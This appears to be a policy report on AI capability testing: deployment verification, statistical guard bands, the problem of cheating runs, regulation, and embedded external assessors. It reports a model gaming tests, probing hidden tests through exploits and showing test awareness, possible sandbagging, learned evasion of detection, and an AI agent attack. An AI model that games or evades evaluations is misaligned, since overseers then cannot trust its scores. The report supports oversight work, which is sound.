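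Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheaper check for this kind of comparison over time. At a temperature of zero, a model should always pick its most likely next token. But for a few prompts, two tokens are almost tied, and tiny numerical differences change which one the model picks. Even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie, so the model then gives the same answer every time. The auditor finds five such prompts, records 50 answers to each, and later sends each prompt three more times for comparison.

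The team monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public list of changes confirmed that one of these occurred when the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. Each check took only 15 requests, and the team estimated that hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per service per year. Because the method reacts to almost any change, including a harmless software update, it is more useful for flagging services to investigate than for explaining what changed.

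Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag an unchanged service about 18 times a year. If the auditor repeated the test after each alarm and acted only if the service was flagged again, false alarms would lead to action about once a year, provided they were due to chance. Repeating the test would not help if an unusual but legitimate setting caused them.

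None of these tests can find a stronger model that the developer offers only to selected customers, because the auditor never receives its answers.

### When the proof covers only the test questions

A cryptographic proof can show that a model with a certain fingerprint got a certain score without showing how the model will behave in use. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a sound proof about a fixed set of test inputs does not necessarily show how the model behaves on other inputs, even similar ones. They propose stricter security definitions that address this gap and a general template for audit protocols, which they prove meets those definitions.

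### What an identity claim should list

A developer that claims to have released the tested model should therefore specify more than its name and a fingerprint. The specification in *DiFR* is a useful start: it lists the model's architecture and weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the random seed. A claim about a whole service also has to cover the software around the model. For example:

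> From 1 March to 31 May, every answer in our app and programming interface comes from the weights with fingerprint A, at 16-bit precision, on serving software version B. The temperature is at most 1. The system prompt, excluding the date and the user's name, has fingerprint C. The model can use web search and a programming tool, but no other tools. It can use up to 100,000 tokens per answer. We may update the safety filters and will log the fingerprint of each version. If our router sends a question to another model, we will name that model in the reply.

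Next to each item, the developer should list the corresponding test setting, so that readers can see where customers get more tools or computing power than the assessor had. If the assessor tested a helpful-only model, the claim should also include that model's fingerprint and an explanation of how the released version was derived from it.

The developer should also state what supports each item. An attestation might cover the weights, the precision and the system prompt, while an assessor might have inspected the router's rules. Outsiders may have only the developer's word that no customer gets a different system. If the developer makes this clear, an auditor can focus its checks on the parts that nobody else has verified.

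## How should an ambiguous result be decided before testing starts?

Even if the deployed system matches the tested one, the score may not show whether the model is below the capability threshold. One common cause is sampling error. A test covers only some of the tasks that someone might give the model, so a score near the threshold may fall below it by luck. Adding tasks reduces this uncertainty.

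Tests can also give conflicting results. A model might do badly on written virology questions but help novices a great deal in a laboratory, and asking it more virology questions won't show which result better reflects the risk. Evaluators may also dispute whether runs are valid if the model cheated or recognised the test, and the score depends on how they count those runs.

A decision rule assigns a conclusion to each of these results in advance, and the developer can register it with the rest of its assessment plan.

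### What testing laboratories agree beforehand

Laboratories that check products against specifications already face this problem. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for their work, requires a laboratory to agree a decision rule with any customer who wants a pass or fail verdict, unless the specification already contains one. The laboratory must also document the risk of a wrong verdict and state the rule in its report. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories, explains that the laboratory and customer should agree the rule before the measurement because the same reading can pass under one rule and fail under another.

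The simplest rule passes any item whose measured value is within the limit. If the reading is exactly on the limit, there is a 50% chance that the item is really over it. A guard band lowers this risk by moving the pass line to the safe side. For an upper limit, JCGM (2012), an international committee that writes guides on measurement, gives the formula

A = T − w,

where A is the acceptance limit (the highest value that passes), T is the threshold and w is the guard band. Laboratories usually set w as a multiple of U, the expanded uncertainty, which is about twice the standard deviation of the measurement. For normally distributed errors, ILAC lists these risks:

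| Guard band | Highest chance that an item that passes is really over the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 0.83 U | 5% |
| U | 2.5% |
| 1.5 U | 0.16% |
| 3 U | 1 in a million |

A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. In JCGM's example, police measure speeds using a radar with an uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, they should issue a ticket only if the radar reads about 107 km/h or more. This protects innocent drivers but lets some speeding drivers go.

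Dangerous capability tests need the guard band below the threshold, because wrongly clearing a model is usually the worse mistake. Company policies don't always reflect this. In METR's collection of safety policies from December 2025, Amazon promised safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. Read literally, that wording would not require safeguards for a model with an unclear result.

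The laboratory system also depends on the rule being chosen by someone who bears the risk of a false pass. ILAC notes that the customer, who receives the verdict, specifies the rule and takes that risk. A developer that commissions a test of its own model is the customer, but other people would bear most of the harm if the model wrongly passed. A regulator, or another body acting for the public, should therefore set the guard band or at least approve it.

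That body should also decide how to calculate the uncertainty, since a developer could narrow the guard band by leaving out some sources of error. The World Anti-Doping Agency uses a fixed guard band for all laboratories, whatever their own uncertainty. A standard for AI tests could do the same.

Some product standards contain no decision rule and don't mention uncertainty. In these cases, UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from Britain's national accreditation body, tells laboratories to agree the missing requirements with the customer first. It calls a verdict that ignores uncertainty "worthless". Most capability thresholds for AI similarly describe an ability without specifying how sure anyone must be that a model lacks it.

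### Putting the burden of proof on safety

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no effect, and a small study may fail to detect a real one, as Lakens (2017) points out in *Equivalence Tests*. So if researchers find no significant difference between novices who have a model's help and novices who don't, they can't conclude from that alone that the model gives no dangerous help.

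*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) lists nine public evaluations of how much AI models help people with harmful tasks. Researchers found no significant effect in six of them, one of which had only eight participants per group.

An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption. The researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter and assume the true effect is at least that large. They then calculate how likely a result as low as theirs would be under this assumption. If the probability is below 5%, they reject the assumption and conclude the effect is smaller. The full test checks both directions, but for a dangerous capability only the upper limit matters.

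With an ordinary test, a developer that hopes to find no effect benefits from having few participants, but with an equivalence test, a small study usually can't clear the model. By the approximation in Lakens's paper, eight people per group would reliably exclude only differences of more than about 1.5 standard deviations, which is a very large effect.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends equivalence tests with limits fixed in advance and studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern, such as a fivefold improvement in performance.

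However, equivalence tests account for chance but not bias. If testers make little effort to draw out what the model can do, a large study will produce a precise score that is too low.

### An example with 200 tasks

Suppose a test has 200 independent tasks, the model attempts each one once, and the threshold is a true success rate of 50%. For a model exactly at the threshold, the score has a standard deviation of

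√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points.

A one-sided test at the 95% level needs a guard band of 1.645 standard deviations, or 5.8 points. The acceptance limit is therefore 50 − 5.8 ≈ 44%, so the model is cleared only if it solves 88 tasks or fewer. The exact false-clearance risk at 88 is 5.2%, so a rule that strictly caps the risk at 5% would set the limit at 87. By the same reasoning, a score of 56% or more shows that the model exceeds the threshold.

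A score of 46% is below 50% but unresolved, because the true rate could plausibly be as high as 52%. The table shows how often models with different true rates would fall in each zone.

| True success rate | Ruled out (44% or less) | Unresolved | Shown to exceed (56% or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 89% | 11% | Under 0.1% |
| 45% | 42% | 58% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 55% | 0.1% | 58% | 42% |
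| 60% | Under 0.1% | 11% | 89% |

A model truly at 45% will more likely than not get an unresolved result, so the rule for the middle zone will often determine the outcome. A narrower guard band would shrink that zone but clear dangerous models more often. With a three-point band, a model exactly at the threshold would pass this test about 22% of the time.

Adding tasks is a better way to shrink the middle zone. With about 420 tasks, a score of 46% would be low enough for a rule-out. The added tasks have to be new, because rerunning the same 200 reduces chance variation in the model's answers but not in the testers' choice of tasks.

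Even careful work can leave out the guard band. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) discusses using confidence bounds to support safety claims, but in one of its examples an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below a threshold of 0.25. If that score were a failure rate, 200 trials would be enough to support the conclusion at the 95% level, but with only 50 trials the true rate could plausibly be above 0.25.

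### Three defaults for the middle zone

The most cautious default is to treat an unresolved model as above the threshold. With no other evidence, a score of 46% leaves about a 13% chance that the true rate is above a 50% threshold. This comes from JCGM's formula for the probability that an item meets its specification, Φ((T − y)/u), where T is the threshold, y is the score and u is the score's standard deviation. At that probability, the cautious default is worthwhile if clearing a dangerous model would do more than about seven times as much harm as applying unnecessary safeguards.

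By the same calculation, a model that scores at the acceptance limit of 44.2% has about a 5% chance of being over the threshold. A 95% rule requires safeguards for any higher score, which makes sense if a missed danger is about 19 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is a judgement about how much risk society should accept, which is another reason not to leave it to the developer.

This default also gives the developer a reason to improve the test. If its model's true score is 40%, doubling the number of tasks will almost certainly clear the model.

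The rule could instead send models with ambiguous results for more testing. ISO's *Statistical methods* (2022), a guideline on checking products against limits, recommends a second stage of testing if and only if the uncertainty interval after the first stage includes the limit. ISO notes that this makes it easier to clear acceptable items close to the limit but slightly raises the risk of clearing unacceptable ones.

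In the example, testers could add 200 fresh tasks and pool them with the first 200. The acceptance limit for the combined score would then be about 46%. A model with a true rate of 45% would have a 68% chance of being accepted after one or two stages, up from 42%. For a model exactly at the threshold, the chance would rise from 5% to about 8%.

If the default response to an ambiguous result is more testing, the plan still needs a further default, because the second result may also be unclear. ISO states that its guideline gives no rules for acting on an inconclusive result.

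A third option is to refer unresolved models to an outside panel. Its members could consider evidence that a formula would miss, such as whether the model failed on the tasks that matter most for an attack. A panel is less useful when a score is unclear only because of chance, since experts can't tell from 92 correct answers out of 200 whether the model was lucky.

Referring the decision to a panel also moves discretion rather than removing it. The developer should not choose the members after seeing the result. The panel needs a deadline, a default decision in case it cannot agree, and the right to publish its conclusion. Otherwise, a developer could treat a pending review as permission to release the model.

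### Why retests need a cap

Suppose a rule allows a developer to retest an unresolved model on fresh tasks as often as it likes, judging each test separately. A model exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of passing each time. Over five independent tests, the chance of at least one false clearance is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

After ten tests it is 40%. The developer might disclose every test and still believe that the last one, run after a small improvement in the method, was the best.

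The rule can prevent this by fixing the number of tests and how to combine their results. If it allows five separate tests but keeps the total risk at 5%, each test can carry a risk of only about 1%. The acceptance limit for each test would then fall from 44% to about 42%. Pooling the results usually makes better use of the data, because the results from earlier tasks still count.

UKAS gives an example of a decision rule that includes a retest. A product whose pressure should not exceed 120 kPa passes at or below 120 kPa and fails above 130 kPa, provided the uncertainty is no more than 2 kPa. Any other result leads to a retest. The example does not limit the number of retests, so a laboratory could keep measuring a product at 125 kPa indefinitely. An AI developer whose rule had no limit could also keep retesting its model, and would have a commercial reason to do so.

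### When tests disagree

A developer might run three tests for the same threshold, each with a 5% chance of passing a model exactly at the threshold and no higher chance of passing one above it. If the developer clears a model for passing any one test, and the tests are independent, a model exactly at the threshold on all three has a 14% chance of being cleared. Requiring it to pass all three keeps the risk of a false clearance at 5% or less, because a model at or above the threshold on any one test must still pass that test.

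The cautious rule causes more false alarms. A model with a true rate of 40% on each of three 200-task tests has an 89% chance of passing each one but about a 70% chance of passing all three. The developer can reduce false alarms by making the tests longer or by using only tests that are good evidence about the threshold.

Researchers who run many tests often set a stricter standard for each one, to avoid mistaking chance results for discoveries. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that strict corrections like this can hide real risks, and suggests reporting results both with and without them. When testers are looking for signs of danger, a stricter standard makes a warning easier to dismiss.

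The rule could also rank the tests. For example, a well-run study of people working in a laboratory could outrank a multiple-choice exam because it is closer to the harm in question. But the plan must specify what counts as well run. If participants drop out or barely use the model, a low score in the laboratory shouldn't cancel a high score on the exam.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating runs

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model it had caught cheating unusually often. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

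METR's standard method is to count a cheating attempt as a failure, even if the model gets the right answer. METR also calculated the results under two other treatments. The last column of the table applies a hypothetical rule, which neither METR nor OpenAI uses, that a model is below the threshold if its whole interval is under 50 hours.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result with a 50-hour threshold |
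|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Unresolved |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Apparently above |

The same runs could therefore support three different conclusions. A developer free to decide afterwards how to treat them could choose the option it liked and give a respectable reason for it. METR instead published all three estimates and concluded that none was a robust measurement.

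Each treatment has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when testing whether a model can do useful work honestly, but in a dangerous capability test it may lower the score of a model that could have solved the task another way. Cheating can also be a warning sign. Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, a skill that could be relevant to hacking.

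Discarding attempts in which the model cheated avoids having to score them, but models may cheat most on the hardest tasks. METR found that this left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting these attempts as successes gives an upper bound, but it may be far too high. METR got 270 hours this way, which it considered well outside the range its tasks can measure reliably.

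In the 200-task example, suppose the model solves 80 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 100. If the cheating attempts count as failures, it scores 40% and passes. If testers discard them, it scores 44.4% on the remaining 180 tasks, just over the acceptance limit, which is slightly lower with fewer tasks. If they count as successes, it scores 50%. A cautious rule would clear the model only if it passed with every cheating attempt counted as a success, so this result would be unresolved.

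The testers could then fix the loopholes and rerun those 20 tasks. If the model solved six of them honestly, its total would be 86 out of 200, or 43%, and it would pass. If it solved 12, the total would be 46%, and the rule for the middle zone would apply. A rule set before testing should require these fixes and reruns, but only for the tasks on which the model cheated. Otherwise the developer might also find reasons to rerun some tasks that the model solved.

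A rule set before METR's evaluation could have settled which estimate counted, how many cheating attempts would invalidate the test, and what should happen next. METR already had part of such a rule in its standard scoring method, but applying that method mechanically would have given 11.3 hours, a reassuring figure that METR itself did not trust. A pre-set rule therefore needs to specify both the scoring method and when to abandon it.

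METR instead used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to infer that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. It concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

That conclusion may well be right, but the evidence for it is indirect. A long-term trend can't show whether a particular model is an exception, and a comparison with existing models is reassuring only if those models were safely below the threshold. A pre-set rule could have specified which substitute evidence was acceptable and how strong it had to be, although it could not have made the time-horizon measurement more accurate.

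OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) puts Sol below the company's lower "High" threshold for self-improvement. METR's published conclusion covered only the higher threshold, so it does not independently confirm OpenAI's.

This kind of dispute may become more common. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

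### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which is harder to correct for than cheating. METR observed that Sol often showed awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. This doesn't mean Sol held back, but testers can't always tell whether a model has.

If testers treated every failed run as a success when the model showed signs of recognising the test, hardly any capable model would pass. The rule could instead require them to compare runs with and without these signs, or ordinary tasks with better-disguised versions. If the model did clearly worse when it seemed to recognise the test, testers could not use its low score to clear it.

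Adding more tests of the same kind may not help. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that detects it is being tested and follows one strategy throughout. Each answer reveals something about the strategy, but all the answers together can reveal no more about how dangerous the model is than the strategy itself does. If dangerous and harmless models adopt the same strategy, even a million answers will not distinguish them.

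The paper also shows that testers with realistic budgets cannot rule out sufficiently rare harms just by failing to observe them. For example, if a model causes harm in one of every 10,000 conversations, testers would need about 30,000 independent conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it. In such cases, the paper recommends that evaluators require other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

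For dangerous capabilities, that evidence could come from fine-tuning the model or examining its internal activity. The rule should specify the required evidence in advance, because a developer has little reason to look for it after getting a low score.

A fall in detected cheating may mean that a model has learned to avoid detection, and a rule that automatically treated the fall as an improvement would miss this possibility. METR considered it a good sign that OpenAI had detected and shared Sol's bad behaviour, but warned that, for this reason, it might worry more if future models showed much less.

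Laboratories have a useful precedent for tests that depend on conditions or judgement. In one of UKAS's examples, an examiner classifies the smell of a sample. The laboratory may report the classification only if the sample was prepared correctly and kept at the right temperature, and if the examiner has shown at least 99.5% reliability in a daily proficiency test. A rule for an AI test can likewise check whether the runs are valid before anyone looks at the score:

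| Result of the 200-task test | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The model did clearly worse when it seemed to recognise the test | No rule-out without evidence from fine-tuning or internal activity |
| It cheated on more than 20 tasks | Test invalid; repair it and start again once |
| 88 or fewer solved, counting cheating attempts as successes | Below the threshold |
| 112 or more solved honestly | Above the threshold |
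| Anything else | Repair and rerun the tasks on which it cheated, then add 200 fresh tasks; below the threshold if it solves 183 or fewer of all 400, otherwise treat as above |

The limits of 20 cheating attempts and one repair are arbitrary, and experts might choose different ones. These limits would still restrict the developer as long as nobody could change them after seeing the score.

### False alarms

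A cautious rule will sometimes impose safeguards on models that don't need them. Such a model may refuse customers' legitimate questions about biology, and researchers may have to apply for access. The developer pays for extra security and may lose business to a competitor.

The choice of statistical method can make this worse. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems with Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a safe margin without assuming much about the data. The paper acknowledges that the margin is very conservative, so developers might retrain or abandon models that are in fact safe enough. In the 200-task example, the inequality would require a guard band of 8.7 points, compared with 5.8 under the ordinary calculation. A model with a true rate of 45% would then pass 14% of the time instead of 42%. In return, the risk of falsely clearing a model at the threshold would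 drop from the intended 5% to under 1%.

A rule can avoid every false clearance by never clearing anything. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) fixed pass and fail criteria for its own assurance method in advance. The method stayed within its 5% limit on false assurances only because it issued no assurances, so it failed a separate requirement to certify at least 80% of safe cases. A standards body could set a similar requirement, for example that a model with a true rate of 40% must have at least an 85% chance of passing, and lengthen the test if the rule does not meet it.

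Developers have already accepted some false alarms. OpenAI and Anthropic have both applied stricter safeguards to models when they could not rule out a dangerous capability. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI describes all three models in the family as "treated" as High capability for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry. These safeguards are also easier to reverse than a release. A developer can relax a model's filters if later testing rules out the capability, but it can't take back help the model has already given to an attacker.

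### Wrong thresholds

A guard band covers uncertainty about the score, not about the threshold. If a model that solves 35% of the tasks can already help someone build a weapon, ruling out danger at 44% gives false confidence, however carefully the testers calculated the 44%. The threshold could also be so low that harmless models fail.

JCGM treats limits as fixed but notes that people may be unsure where to set them in areas such as food safety and environmental protection. ISO advises against building measurement uncertainty into the limit. Keeping the two separate would also help with AI tests. Experts would choose a threshold based on the harm they want to prevent, and statisticians would then add a guard band to allow for measurement uncertainty. If both groups added a hidden margin, nobody would know how cautious the final rule was.

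New evidence should lead to a new threshold, but if a developer raises the threshold after its model scores 52%, readers can't tell whether the developer has learned something or merely wants to release the model. One solution is to let a new threshold apply only to models whose testing has not begun, unless the change makes the rule stricter.

### Unforeseen results and overrides

No decision rule can anticipate every result. A model might solve only 30% of the tasks but succeed on all of those that experts consider the hardest steps in building a weapon. Another might score 47% because a faulty answer key marked several wrong answers as correct. In its safety policy, as METR recorded it in December 2025, Microsoft defends descriptive thresholds by saying they offer "important flexibility" while the understanding of AI risks is still developing.

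A default with an override keeps that flexibility without letting the developer use it unnoticed. The rule's conclusion stands unless a named person or body overrides it. Before the model's release, whoever overrides it must publish the original conclusion, the new one, the reasons and any evidence that isn't hazardous. In the case of the faulty answer key, this would take a page or two, and other experts could check the correction.

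The requirements for adding safeguards need not match those for lifting them. An assessor who finds an unexpected danger should be able to impose safeguards immediately and explain the decision afterwards. A developer should need the agreement of someone outside the company to lift safeguards. The override could also expire after a few months unless new tests supported it.

A public list of overrides would let readers see patterns. One reasoned exception is normal, but if a developer had overridden five of its last six unfavourable results, readers could conclude that the rule no longer restricted it. If several developers made many overrides for the same reason, that would suggest the rule itself was wrong.

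METR's treatment of Sol was close to an override of this kind. METR had a standard figure, decided not to rely on it, and published its reasons along with the alternatives. But it did so under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions and that both sides understood the review to be about confidential information. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. If an assessor is to have the power to override a reassuring result, a contract signed before testing starts should guarantee its right to publish that decision.

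## Who can require these limits, and what have developers accepted?

A limit on a developer's discretion works only if someone can enforce it. A government can do this by law, and an assessor or a large customer can by contract. Otherwise, the limit depends on the developer's promise, which the developer can usually change.

European law already covers part of what a decision rule would do. Laws in Europe and the United States do much less about registered test plans, the choice of checkpoint, or proof that the deployed model is the one tested. Outside assessors have gained most of their recent access through voluntary agreements with developers.

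### Decision rules in European and American law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include helping people make weapons or carry out major cyberattacks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. Developers that don't sign must comply in another way. The European Commission can fine developers that break the Act's rules up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

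Developers that sign the safety chapter must write a framework that explains in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. They normally do this by defining risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. When developers compare a model with these tiers, they must add a safety margin for possible errors, such as weak elicitation, and for improvements after the test. They may go ahead with a model only if they find the risks acceptable.

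The safety margin serves the same purpose as a guard band, but the code doesn't specify its size. In the earlier example of a 200-task test with a 50% threshold, a 95% rule needed a guard band of 5.8 points. One developer could choose that margin and another could choose one point. The Commission could argue that one point was too small, but the developer would set both the tier and the margin first.

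OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar structure. It has risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation, and for loss of control. A separate section covers deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework describing their capability thresholds and how they test for them. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

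SB 53 therefore turns some voluntary promises into legal duties, but it doesn't require a safety margin or a default for unclear results. It may even discourage precise rules. A company takes little legal risk by promising to "consider the evidence as a whole," but it can easily be caught breaking a promise to treat any score of 47% or higher as unresolved.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million.

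### The other three limits

None of these laws requires a developer to register its assessment plan. European developers that follow the code send the Commission's AI Office their framework and, around the time of release, a report on the model. The framework is too general to specify the number of runs or the elicitation effort, and the developer writes the report after seeing the results. Regulators could fill this gap by also requiring developers to file a test plan.

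The code goes further on outside assessors, requiring developers to have qualified independent evaluators test a model unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone suitable. Before relying on the second exception, developers are expected to search early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. However, the developer appoints the evaluators, and the code doesn't give evaluators the right to choose which checkpoint they test.

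Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission a stronger power. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's information is insufficient or a systemic risk needs investigating. It can demand access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, and it leaves the detailed arrangements to implementing rules. This power could let a public body choose which version to test, but it is meant for investigations, not for checking every model before release.

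American states require less. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when it releases a model, disclose how far they were involved, but the law sets no minimum for their involvement. A federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers to take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy and to hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Developers that deployed a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

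No law in the EU, California or New York requires cryptographic proof that a deployed model is the tested one. California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that knowingly released a stronger model under a tested model's score might break this rule, but it could be enforced only if someone discovered the switch. A government agency or bank that buys access to a model could require attestation in its contract, but this would cover only the service that customer receives.

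### From approved publications to embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts at the time, which required outside assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing their research. One excerpt classed the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an assessor bound by it could not freely tell readers how OpenAI had restricted the assessor's work. OpenAI said it reviewed publications to protect confidential information and check facts, and pointed to several reports published after this review.

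In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies promised to let independent assessors work inside their organisations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" shortly after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. These are promises rather than laws, so their value depends on the agreements that followed.

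### Anthropic's terms for METR

The arrangement Anthropic announced in October changed what METR could see and publish. The company brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

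A METR review from the same month followed the older terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from a single document, Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Under the new terms, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and the company redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR, Anthropic did not want confidential information to help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

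Readers therefore saw more redactions after METR's formal rights improved, probably because METR had seen far more information worth protecting. The right to publish a conclusion doesn't let readers check it, particularly when, as METR reports, much of the hidden evidence could support several interpretations. Anthropic's reason is still plausible, because details of how a company speeds up AI research could help competitors do the same, which might increase the risk.

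METR also disagreed with Anthropic in its reviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR was more critical in its earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report. It wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

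Publishing these disagreements is useful to readers, but it doesn't settle whether a threshold has been crossed. A decision rule could give the assessor's view more weight, for example by treating a threshold as crossed if the assessor finds that plausible and the company cannot rule it out.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

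| Assessor | Subject | Control over what it examines | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI provides selected models and checkpoints | Two reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Works mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers | Findings as the work progresses |
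| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within that run | Subject to the general terms |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI approves or declines requests for more access | One report, with no results on internal-only models |

METR has the most freedom to decide what to investigate. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms, which let METR choose its own searches and elicitation experiments and take samples from relevant checkpoints. The terms focus on OpenAI's "largest" run, which leaves less room for argument than asking for the "most capable" model, because the sizes of runs are easier to compare than abilities. But in this first phase, METR can only choose what to investigate within that run.

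Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms. Under these terms, Transluce staff have six weeks of access from early December to "a handful" of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, selected tests, and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and testing. OpenAI must approve the staff beforehand and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

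Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. These records could show outsiders how much a developer influenced an assessment, just as a deviation log shows changes to a plan. They would omit anything the assessor did not know to request.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because a developer may use its most capable model internally for months before release. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee can learn about problems in internal models that Transluce must leave out of its public report.

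Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the committee. If that doesn't resolve them, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee can halt a model's release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had delayed releases. The committee belongs to the non-profit that oversees the company, so it is more independent than an executive but less so than a court or regulator.

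Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affected its conclusions.

A stricter rule applies to what employees tell Apollo, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined. For example, if an employee mentioned that OpenAI had tested eight versions of a model and reported one, Apollo would need to find the test logs or get OpenAI's confirmation before publishing this. The rule prevents a casual or mistaken remark from becoming a public accusation, but it also lets OpenAI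 withhold the kind of lead that is hardest for outsiders to find.

Apollo and Transluce published the subjects of their assessments before completing the work. This is a partial form of registration, since readers will notice if one of Apollo's four announced questions is missing from its reports. But neither announcement specifies which results would lead to which conclusion.

### Criticism of OpenAI's programme

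Critics mainly object that the agreements provide much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx also pointed out that no assessor can read the company's Slack messages, where employees discuss their work.

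This matters for finding hidden versions or tests. An assessor can ask only for documents it knows about, but colleagues' conversations may reveal that others exist. Von Arx said employees help assessors find their blind spots.

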